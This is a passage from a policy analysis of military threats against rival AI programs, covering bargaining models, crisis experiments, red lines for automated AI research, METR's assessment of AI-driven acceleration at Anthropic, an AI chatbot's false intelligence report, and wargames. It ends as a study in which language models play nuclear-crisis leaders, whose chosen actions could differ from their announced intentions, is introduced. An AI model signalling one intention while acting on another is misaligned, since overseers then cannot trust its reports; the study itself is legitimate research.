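A more serious criticism is that the threatening state should have options besides striking or giving way. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, ask why a state would stop bargaining and fight a costly war when both sides know that better deals exist. In Fearon's model, the dissatisfied state cannot make a counteroffer. Powell's model allows counteroffers, but a state can go to war only in rounds when the other side makes the offer, so the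 dissatisfied state has no bargaining power and no reason to make one. Leventoğlu and Tarar let either state go to war in any round. If the dissatisfied state is patient enough, some outcomes then carry no risk of war, because it answers a low offer with a counteroffer that the other side accepts. The risk-return outcome is still possible, and it is the only one if the dissatisfied state is impatient.

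States have sometimes settled disputes through repeated offers instead of war. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded the whole French Congo in exchange for accepting a French protectorate in Morocco. After several rounds of offers, it settled for considerably less, without a war. A threatening state could likewise respond to a rival's AI program by proposing limits. But Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that a state may be in a hurry if its rival is growing stronger while they talk. A government that expects its rival to be out of reach within months would gain little from a settlement that takes a year. The risk-return tradeoff therefore seems more likely to apply to automated AI research than to a dispute over colonies.

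### Larger stakes

If the full program's value to the target state doubles to 120, the cutoff in the simple case rises from 0.6 to 0.75. When the state can choose how far to go, it runs 83 percent of the program instead of 67 percent, and the chance of a strike rises to 42 percent.

Doubling the harm to the threatening state has the opposite effect. A strike becomes twice as likely at any level of the program, and the target state cuts back to a sixth of the program, where the chance of a strike is only 17 percent. If the prize and the harm both double, the target state runs a third of the program and again accepts a one-in-three chance of a strike. If the race mattered more to both sides, the program would then be smaller but no less likely to be struck.

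Relying on the target state to retreat that far would be unwise. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory game in which a rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the odds of winning shifted toward the rising player. Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller. Rising players could have adjusted their offers to a larger shift, as the target state adjusts its program in the illustration, but they evidently did not adjust them enough to keep the peace equally often. The comparison is loose, because the declining player also had to fear what the rising player would offer later.

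The threatening state acts on the harm its leaders expect, and they may expect very little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war. Their dismissal would lower *q*, but a target state that noticed it would take its program further. If the threatening state expected only half the harm, the target state would run the full program, and the chance of a strike would fall only from 33 to 25 percent. Complacency is also harder to count on now that Trump and Xi have agreed to regular talks about AI's risks.

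The harm also depends on the target state's intentions. In the games in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), only the state building powerful AI knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. At any level of *x*, a rival that expects restraint has less reason to strike.

### A strike that only delays

If the target state can rebuild after a strike and recover 30 of the 40 it would otherwise have lost, *L* falls to 10 and the cutoff in the simple case rises to 0.86. If it could recover more than it lost in the strike, it would continue its program even if it were certain of being attacked.

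The chance of a strike can rise or fall, depending on whether a delay is enough for the threatening state. If a delay would let it catch up, a strike prevents all the harm it fears. It is then as willing to strike as before, but the target state has less to lose, so the target state runs 92 percent of the program and the chance of a strike rises to 46 percent. If the rebuilt program would still do half the harm, a strike is worth only half as much to the threatening state. The chance of a strike then falls to 25 percent, even though the target state runs the full program.

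### When stopping means losing the race

So far, we have assumed that stopping is worth 0. But a target state that stops may fall behind its rival. If falling behind would mean a loss of *R*, the state should continue whenever *q* is below (*G* + *R*)/(*G* + *L*). With *R* = 20 and the original numbers, the cutoff rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In the model with a choice of *x*, if the loss from falling behind shrinks steadily as the program grows, the target state runs 88 percent of the program and accepts a 44 percent chance of a strike.

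Once *R* is as large as *L*, even a threat certain to be carried out won't work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND think MAIM may face this problem, because a state that halts its AI development loses its program just as surely as one whose program is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote them, reply that a threat can be useful without stopping a program. It can target an especially risky method, such as fully automated research, giving the rival a reason to choose a safer one.

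The reply is reasonable. A state should lose less by giving up one method than by giving up its whole program, which makes *R* smaller. If the rival spends money on protecting its data centers instead, that reduces *G*. Rehman and colleagues' comparison also holds only if an attack would destroy only the program. It therefore fits hacking better than a missile strike, which would kill people and might start a war, so the rival could lose much more than it would by halting.

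*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by comparing an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike has a chance π of disarming the enemy. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and causes damage *D*. With a fixed cost *I*, the prize must be worth at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π to justify attacking. This threshold rises with *D*, so there is more reason to wait when the war would be more destructive. If π is one-half and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth 1,020 when the damage is 1,000, and 2,020 when it is 2,000.

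In the paper's AGI race, the damage from a global catastrophe drops out of the corresponding formula because a state that waits does not make the catastrophe any less likely. But the model assumes that nobody can credibly threaten to retaliate. A credible threat to strike would again give the target state a reason to wait, so the result describes a race in which threats have already failed.

A state that stops its AI program does not necessarily lose if its rival stops too. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, and Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. If the target state believed that, *R* would shrink and the cutoff would fall back toward 0.6.

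### What people do in experiments

The models assume that people learn about an opponent from what the opponent does. Tingley and Wang (2010) tested this in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* with 96 undergraduates in 12 sessions. Each player had a private value for fighting, similar to resolve, drawn at random around an average of zero. The challenger could leave things alone, in which case both players received 0, or challenge the defender. The defender could then resist or give in. If the defender gave in, the challenger gained 0.5 points and the defender lost 0.3. If the defender resisted, the challenger had to fight or back down. If the challenger fought, each player received 0.5 plus their private value. If the challenger backed down, the defender gained 0.5 and the challenger lost 0.1 in some sessions and 0.3 in others.

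After seeing what an opponent did, players estimated the opponent's private value, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. The averages were:

| What the opponent did | True value, low cost of backing down | Estimate, low cost | True value, high cost of backing down | Estimate, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Did not challenge | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.87 | −1.44 |
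| Resisted | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Did not resist | −1.93 | −1.19 | −1.88 | −1.36 |

The estimates moved in the right direction, but usually not far enough. Challengers who met no resistance were facing opponents with very little appetite for a fight, even less than the challengers estimated. About a third of these challengers gave an estimate of exactly zero, as if they had learned nothing. Challenges were the only case in which players did not adjust too cautiously, and there they slightly overestimated their opponents.

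A government that behaved the same way would learn too little when a rival let its AI program continue, and might stop sooner than it had to. It would also be slow to give up a belief that the rival was bluffing, which is more dangerous. The game is only modest evidence for either prediction. When a defender gave in, the game ended, so the challenger's estimate affected only a small payment for accuracy. The average player also earned as much from fighting as a challenger earned when the defender gave in, so the results are weak evidence of how cautious people would be if a fight could destroy their country.

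Tingley and Wang also found that more than 90 percent of defenders' choices were the best available given their stated beliefs, assuming challengers played as the theory predicts. Most defenders seem to have acted on their beliefs, even when they had learned too little.

A newer experiment, in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025), deals more directly with calling a bluff. A coin flip makes the first player strong or weak, and only that player knows the result. The first player then concedes or escalates. If the first player escalates, the second player must concede or fight. In one of the game's four versions, the second player lost 4 points by conceding, won 8 by fighting a weak opponent, and lost 8 by fighting a strong one. Fighting was therefore 12 points better than conceding against a weak opponent and 4 points worse against a strong one, so the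 second player should fight unless the opponent is more than 75 percent (12/16) likely to be strong.

In standard game theory, weak first players in this version should bluff a third of the time, and second players should call a third of the time. Over the whole experiment, such predictions were less accurate than assuming that these players chose by tossing a coin. However, five-person teams were more likely than individuals to make the choice that paid best against how their opponents actually played.

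These results only partly support the model of testing. The target state's cutoff assumes only that leaders choose the better option given what they expect, and teams did this fairly well. Estimating *q* by working out what a perfectly rational rival would do looks much less reliable.

Even a purely verbal threat may affect *q*. Tingley and Barbara Walter studied cheap talk in a deterrence experiment and concluded that it may matter more than it does in most bargaining models. If so, a verbal threat could deter some target states that, in theory, should ignore it.

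### Whether leaders decide this way

A president deciding whether to defy a threat is unlikely to calculate *G*/(*G* + *L*), but can make the comparison it describes without numbers. Abecassis, of MIRI, argues that deterrence requires only that the threatened state consider the consequences at all, not that it be perfectly rational. Abecassis adds that anyone trying to deter China must account for how its perceptions, values and tolerance for risk may differ.

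The diplomatic record supports part of the model. According to Fearon, leaders in crises very often revise their beliefs about an opponent's willingness to fight. But he knows of no clear case of leaders taking an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that their own side was less likely to win a war. In a dispute over AI, leaders may therefore learn about a rival's resolve but little about whether its hackers could succeed.

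Governments also make decisions as groups. Kim and colleagues begin with Graham Allison's study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which he argues that policy comes from large organizations and political actors with conflicting aims. They tested how a group's rules affect its choices. When a team fought unless all five members voted not to, second players fought more often than under majority rule in all four versions of the game. An American AI program might be similar. It belongs to private companies and continues by default, so stopping it could require the companies, the White House and Congress to agree. A government could end up testing a threat because it failed to agree on stopping.

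Pride can have the same effect. Delaney points out that giving in to an attack may look weak even when negotiating would be in the country's interest. This is a political version of *R*, since it makes stopping worse for leaders whether or not anyone loses the race. They might look less weak if they said they were slowing down because of their own safety concerns.

The threatening state may not act on calculation either, which can make testing less attractive. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2012) ran an experiment in which one player could pay another to avoid a conflict. In theory, players should accept any binding offer that leaves them better off than fighting, but 30 percent of responders rejected theirs. If anger or misjudgment adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a strike against a program of any size, every level of the program has an expected payoff below zero under the original payoffs,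 and the target state does best to stop.

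## What a test would look like in AI development

In the examples so far, the target state chose the size of its program once, and the threatening state could see the choice. A real AI program grows through thousands of decisions about chips, training runs and staff, and most of the people making them are not thinking about foreign threats. The threatening state has to work out which of these decisions, if any, is a challenge to it. The target state then has to interpret the threatening state's response, including when it does nothing.

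### Probes, pressure and faits accomplis

In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), Alexander George and Richard Smoke examine how American deterrence failed in a series of Cold War crises, and sort the challenges partly by what the challenger believed about the threat. A challenger that is unsure whether the other side will fight may try a limited probe, taking a small step it can reverse and watching the response before going further or withdrawing. A challenger that takes the threat seriously, but thinks the other side has no good way to carry it out, may apply controlled pressure. The Soviet Union did this in 1948, when it blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin and left the Western powers to decide whether to fight their way through. A challenger that expects no response, or none in time, may attempt a fait accompli, taking what it wants so quickly that the other side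 can only accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it.

A test, as used here, is closest to a limited probe. Controlled pressure and faits accomplis can also reveal resolve, but the challenger uses them for other purposes. A state that attempts a fait accompli learns whether the threat was real only after taking the full risk.

Faits accomplis are common, at least in disputes over territory. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman found that since 1918 states had taken territory this way much more often than they had gained it by threats. He later described how states look for gaps in each other's red lines, such as vague wording or a limit nobody can verify, and use them to make gains without attacking anyone.

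An AI program offers plenty of such gaps, but its results may be harder to reverse than the loss of an island, which an army can retake. Once a state has trained a powerful AI system, it can keep copies in many places, and if the system brings the military advantage that the threatening state fears, that state may be unable to undo it. The threatening state therefore has a strong reason to act before the work is finished, when it is still hard to tell how dangerous the work will be.

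Thomas Schelling described a slower method, salami tactics, in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his example, a parent tells a child to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts both feet in, which is not quite being in the water. The child then stands up, wades about, and goes a little deeper. No single move seems worth punishing, and soon the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

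Suppose a rival's full AI program would harm the threatening state by 50, as in the earlier illustration, and the rival builds it in ten equal steps that each add 5. A strike would harm the threatening state by 20. If the strike would wipe out everything built so far, it becomes worthwhile at the fifth step, when the program's total harm reaches 25. But perhaps a strike can prevent only the next step, because the earlier results survive on backup drives and in the engineers' heads. Leaders who look one step ahead would then never strike, because each step does less harm than a strike would. If they counted all the steps still to come, they might strike at the beginning, but they would have to justify a war over a step that did very little harm.

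### Tests, evasion and ordinary work

A target state that wants to test a threat has to let its rival see the step, because nobody learns anything from the rival's inaction if the rival never noticed. A state that is evading the threat hopes to pass the red line before the rival finds out, or to arrange its program so that a strike would achieve little. Most of what happens in an AI laboratory is neither testing nor evasion, such as when engineers train a larger model because customers will pay for it.

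The same step can fit all three descriptions:

| Step | How it could be a test | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Adding computing capacity | The government announces a new site just after the threat and watches the reaction | A company is building for its customers |
| A larger training run | The government publicizes the run, ready to stop it partway | The next product needs one |
| Handing more research to AI | A laboratory openly automates one project for a month | Engineers delegate more each week because it saves time |
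| Keeping a strong model internal | It is a poor test, since the rival may not know that the model exists | The developer is hiding its progress, or has not finished checking the model |
| Moving work to hardened or dispersed sites | The government shows that it expects an attack and means to continue | The developer wants to survive a strike, or has found cheaper electricity |

The rival may see the step, but it has to guess the reason. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The same mistake would be at least as easy to make about the United States, where private companies make most of the decisions. A Chinese analyst who sees an American company double its computing capacity a month after a warning from Beijing could take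 this as Washington's answer, even though the company may have ordered the chips two years earlier without telling anyone in the White House.

American officials could make a similar mistake. If Beijing does nothing about the new chips, they may conclude that it was bluffing, even though they never ran a test and Beijing may never have thought it faced one.

Some of these steps are also harder to reverse than a probe should be. A government can leave new chips switched off or halt a training run halfway. But if AI systems discover a better training method during a month of automated research, the government will still know the method after it stops the research.

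Hardening a program is slow and conspicuous. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. The data center would be extremely difficult to expand later, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They add that even rumors of hardening could frighten other states. A state that started digging only to protect itself might therefore provoke an attack.

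Dispersal is less visible and may happen without anyone planning it. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training AI across many sites will eventually let developers advance without big data centers. Threats to bomb data centers would then lose much of their force, and a threatening state that foresaw this might prefer to act earlier.

### What the threatening state can observe

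Satellites can find a data center, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. AI Frontiers argues that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centers as measures of progress, when new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, even though DeepSeek wanted the world to see it.

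Speed makes this harder, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a foreign intelligence service had understood the first reports. There are also many places to watch. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites. An agent who can find out how far a laboratory has got can probably also steal its work. The target state would therefore have good reason to tighten its security even against a rival that only wanted to know whether it was in danger, and that rival would then see less and have more to fear.

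### Full automation as a red line

A state could cope with poor information more easily if AI development had an obvious stopping point. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country outside the official nuclear powers crosses a fairly clear line when it builds a nuclear bomb. AI development has no such line. The usual candidate is AI that speeds up its own development, which Delaney describes as "quite fuzzy and continuous". A country could slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs without ever making the jump that would prompt its rival to intervene.

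AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines for automated research would work. Even supporters saw a problem with specifying them. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. A benchmark score, for instance, would be easy to write into a warning, but a harmless model might reach it, and a dangerous laboratory might not run the benchmark.

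In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, someone who writes as part of the MAIM team proposes fully automated AI research as a red line. Thousands of AI systems would do the research, probably for months, and a rival could detect and disrupt them. Governments could refine the line over time through official and unofficial talks.

This line is better than a benchmark score because it concerns what the rival fears. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, which would take a great deal of computing power to run and a great deal of secrecy to hide. Their definition is also fairly clear, since it excludes research in which AI only assists people.

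A laboratory could speed up its research greatly without fully automating it. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people would, people do the rest at their usual speed, and the tasks are done one after another. If people still do half of the work, the research goes about twice as fast. If they do a tenth, it goes about nine times as fast, close to the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use to explain why full automation would be so dangerous. In both cases, the laboratory could truthfully say that people were still doing part of its research.

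In this calculation, automating the last tenth of the work would raise the speed from nine times to 100 times, which supports the proposed line. Real research would gain less, because experiments need computing time no matter how quickly they are designed. Still, a threatening state that waited for full automation could find that much of what it feared had already happened.

### The evidence from Anthropic

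By November 2026 this was a practical problem. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. The threshold resembles a red line that a government might draw, though nobody has threatened to attack the company for crossing it. Several well-informed people have tried to establish whether Anthropic has crossed it.

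In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized it for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up substantially before full automation. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below double. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above double plausible.

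METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not the main conclusion. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

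It is unclear when Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed what Anthropic treats as an early warning. On November 9 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second about where the research is heading.

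A foreign government would be in a worse position than METR in some ways. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government relying on public information could easily miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Even released models are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

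An intelligence service might steal the redacted information that METR could not publish. But Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests how a target state would respond if asked to prove that it had not crossed a line. The evidence that would best reassure a rival might also help the rival catch up, and any inspection system would have to get around this problem.

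None of this refutes the proposal to draw the line at full automation. METR was trying to tell whether research had become twice as fast, and its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is far below ten. A rival would probably find a tenfold speedup much easier to recognize, but it would fall further behind by waiting for one. At twice the earlier pace, a country six months behind lacks what used to be a year's progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so a government that waited for a clear violation might have little time left to respond.

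### What the target state learns from silence

Suppose the target state is 70 percent sure that its rival would carry out its threat to strike if the target state took a large step, such as fully automating its research. With the payoffs used earlier, the large step is worth taking only if the chance of a strike is below 60 percent, so for now the target state should not take it. But it could take some small steps first. It assumes that a resolved rival would have a 25 percent chance of responding to each small step, perhaps by hacking a data center, and that a bluffer would never respond.

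In 1,000 such cases, the rival would be resolved in 700 and bluffing in 300. After one small step, 175 of the resolved rivals answer. The other 525 stay silent, as do all 300 bluffers, so 64 percent of the 825 silent rivals are resolved. After a second unanswered step, the resolved share falls to 57 percent, low enough that the large step now looks worthwhile.

Testing can therefore benefit a state that would otherwise have stopped. Suppose the target state loses nothing if a small step goes unanswered, while an answer makes it lose 5 and persuades it to stop. It then gains about 0.7 on average by taking two small steps, and then the large one if neither is answered, compared with 0 for stopping at once.

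The gain is small, and it depends on the guess about how a resolved rival behaves. If a resolved rival was always going to wait for the large step, the target state has learned nothing from the silence, and the chance of a strike is still 70 percent. The large step is then worth −10, not the 3 or so that the target state thinks it is worth. The plan is better than stopping only if the target state is more than 93 percent sure that a resolved rival would sometimes answer small steps.

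It is hard to see how any government could be that sure. A resolved rival has good reasons to wait. If its hackers have found a way into a data center, they may be able to use it only once, and its leaders may want a clear violation to show their voters and allies. It may also have missed the small steps altogether, or have answered them without the target state noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without software bugs, which gives cover to saboteurs. If half of the answers never happen or go unnoticed for such reasons, the chance of a visible answer falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, and silence is much weaker evidence:

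| Unanswered small steps | Belief if a resolved rival visibly answers 25% of the time | Belief if it visibly answers 12.5% of the time | Belief if it waits for the large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 4 | 42% | 58% | 70% |

The students in Tingley and Wang's experiment usually learned too little from their opponents' actions. Here that habit would protect the target state, because cautious leaders would take longer to convince themselves to take the large step.

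Delaney gives two reasons to think that unclear red lines can still deter. First, nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were certain to go unpunished. Second, a state can show where its line is by escalating gradually, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse. The jet comparison has a weakness, because both sides can see a jet on radar and know whose airspace it is in. The argument about gradual escalation is stronger, but it requires the threatening state to respond early, and openly enough that the target state recognizes the response and its engineers don't mistake sabotage for a bug.

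The target state would learn more from a step that a rival that meant its threat could hardly ignore, such as openly handing all of one laboratory's research to AI for a month. But that step is so close to the red line that the rival might respond by striking.

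## How a test could end in war

Suppose the target state tests the threat anyway by announcing that one laboratory will hand all its research to AI for a month. It means to stop if the threatening state objects. The threatening state's analysts see the laboratory's largest data center drawing far more power than usual. They conclude that the trial is a cover and that the target state has begun a dash, an all-out effort to reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. The threatening state's leaders order a missile strike on the data center and the electrical substations that supply it, and plan no further action.

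The target state's leaders see missiles crossing the border. When a military base that shares those substations loses power, they fear that the threatening state will attack their nuclear forces next, so they bomb its launch sites. The threatening state had planned for a single night of strikes, but now hundreds of its soldiers are dead and it must decide how to respond.

Each step in this invented story could result from a mistake, or from a government understanding its situation and taking a risk that turns out badly.

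| What happens | The mistake that could cause it | How it could happen without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The target state takes the step | It underestimates its rival's resolve | It judges the odds correctly and thinks the gamble worthwhile |
| The threatening state strikes | It takes a limited step for a dash | It thinks the step is probably limited but fears the alternative too much to wait |
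| The target state prepares for a larger attack | It takes a limited strike for the opening of a war | It thinks the strike is probably limited but fears being disarmed if it waits |
| Each side retaliates in turn | Each expects the other to stop after one more blow | Each would rather risk a wider war than leave a blow unanswered |

### Bad luck and bad information

In the earlier illustration, the target state ran two-thirds of its full program and accepted a one-in-three chance of a strike. If 300 governments made that choice, about 100 would suffer a strike, even though all 300 had judged the odds correctly. By contrast, the state that took its rival's silence for weakness thought the chance of a strike was 57 percent when it was still 70, and it would have stopped if it had understood how its rival behaved.

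To tell these cases apart, a historian would have to find out what odds the leaders had in mind and whether their evidence supported those odds, because the war alone would not show which case it was.

Better information helps prevent war only if a mistake is leading the states toward it, and it can even make war more likely. With the payoffs used earlier, the target state continues its program if it believes the chance of a strike is below 60 percent. If it believes the chance is 70 percent when it is really 50, it stops, and there is no strike. If a spy then corrects the error, the state continues, and its rival attacks half the time.

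### A limited step that looks like a dash

The threatening state has to tell a dash from everything else its rival might be doing. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 worrying steps are dashes. Its analysts watch for a warning sign, such as a company abruptly moving nearly all its chips from customers to internal research. The sign appears in 90 percent of dashes and 10 percent of other steps.

The analysts will then see the indicator in 45 dashes and 95 other steps. Even though the indicator is fairly good, only 32 percent of the alarms are for real dashes.

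A government might strike anyway. If letting a dash succeed would harm it by 100, waiting would harm it by 32 on average, so a strike that harms it by 20 looks worthwhile. About two-thirds of such strikes would hit a rival that was not making a dash, even though the government had reasoned correctly from accurate facts.

Now suppose the government would lose 50 by striking, so it waits. A second intelligence agency then reports the same warning sign. If its evidence is independent of the first agency's and just as reliable, the chance of a dash rises to 81 percent, and striking is worthwhile. But if the second agency has only rewritten the first one's findings, the chance is still 32 percent, and leaders who mistook the second report for independent evidence would strike when it was better to wait.

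Testing makes the threatening state's job harder, because the steps from which the target state would learn the most are also the most likely to look like a dash for advanced AI.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East. A false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program had circulated in the American military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

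*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look like conventional analysis.

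Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, according to CNN's story as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

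The second half of that remark is a guess about what China would have done. A similar episode in 1993 ended without fighting. The United States wrongly accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. China was furious and demanded an apology but did not get one.

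The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots. The 2026 case shows that one analyst's error can nearly cause an armed operation against a nuclear power, but it is not evidence that AI makes such errors more common. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, emphasizes that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout. That supervision did not help until someone checked the underlying evidence. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

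The case has little to do with AI programs as targets. China was not testing a threat, and the American forces were already fighting a war nearby. The error would also have been easier to discover, because a boarding party could have opened the containers. A missile strike on a data center would destroy much of the evidence about what researchers were doing there, so the attackers might go on believing they had stopped a dash.

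### A limited strike that looks like a larger attack

To reach a data center deep inside a well-defended country, an attacker might first have to jam radars or disable air defenses. It would do the same at the start of a much larger war. The target state's leaders would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether they were facing a limited strike or the start of that war.

Suppose the leaders of the country that was struck lose nothing more by waiting if the strike was limited, but lose 1,000 units if a larger attack follows. If they hit back at once, they lose 80 if the strike was limited, because they have widened the fight, and 400 if a larger attack was coming, because they have destroyed some of the attacker's weapons first. Hitting back is the better choice whenever the chance of a larger attack is above about 12 percent, so even leaders who were 85 percent sure that the strike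 was limited would retaliate.

They could be more patient if their own forces were safe. If a larger attack would cause a loss of 1,000, and hitting back at once would reduce that only to 900, they should wait unless they thought such an attack more than 44 percent likely. This is another reason the submarines and mobile launchers in Fearon's argument matter. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive can take time to find out what its enemy intends.

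A phone call saying the attack was over would prove little, since a state starting a larger war might make the same call. The attacker's choice of targets would be better evidence. If the strike spared radars and military communications, the target state would have more reason to believe the attacker, though the strike might be less likely to succeed.

By this point the target state knows that the threatening state is willing to strike. It could stop its AI program, and the episode would end with a ruined data center. But giving in to an attack may look weak, as Delaney points out, and Hu Xijin's call to treat such an attack as a declaration of war suggests how some of the public might react.

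### What happens in wargames

No government has gone through this whole sequence, but people have acted out parts of it in games. The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams represent governments and technology companies racing to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators which patterns had recurred.

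The facilitators reported that the players often divided into national blocs, and that the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Running the games left the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also found that players rarely cooperated unless governments made them, and that deception was common even after the players had agreed to slow down.

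The games are useful evidence that people think of attacking a leading rival when they are losing, but weak evidence of how often governments would do it. "Often" is the facilitators' impression, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) softens it to "sometimes". The facilitators also helped develop the game and built it around a race, and players who order an attack don't risk losing real cities. The last of these games took place eight months before Hendrycks and his co-authors published MAIM, so the games did not test that proposal. The broad pattern also doesn't show whether the losing side had given a warning that the winner took for a bluff.

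RAND's Two Moonshots exercise concerns an earlier stage, in which a government is deciding how alarmed to be. Predd and colleagues ran it six times. Participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. Participants had to judge whether the Chinese timeline and the company's claim were believable, then recommend a policy to the president.

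Participants' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage. Those who thought it would more seriously considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted to act so quickly that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

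If real officials behave similarly, a government convinced that AGI would be decisive would have a stronger motive to strike and less patience for checking its evidence. A last-minute check prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship. But the exercise ended with advice to an imaginary president, so it doesn't show whether a real president would follow that advice or how China would respond.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

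Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied the later stages in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by having language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since superseded. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They chose at the same time, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

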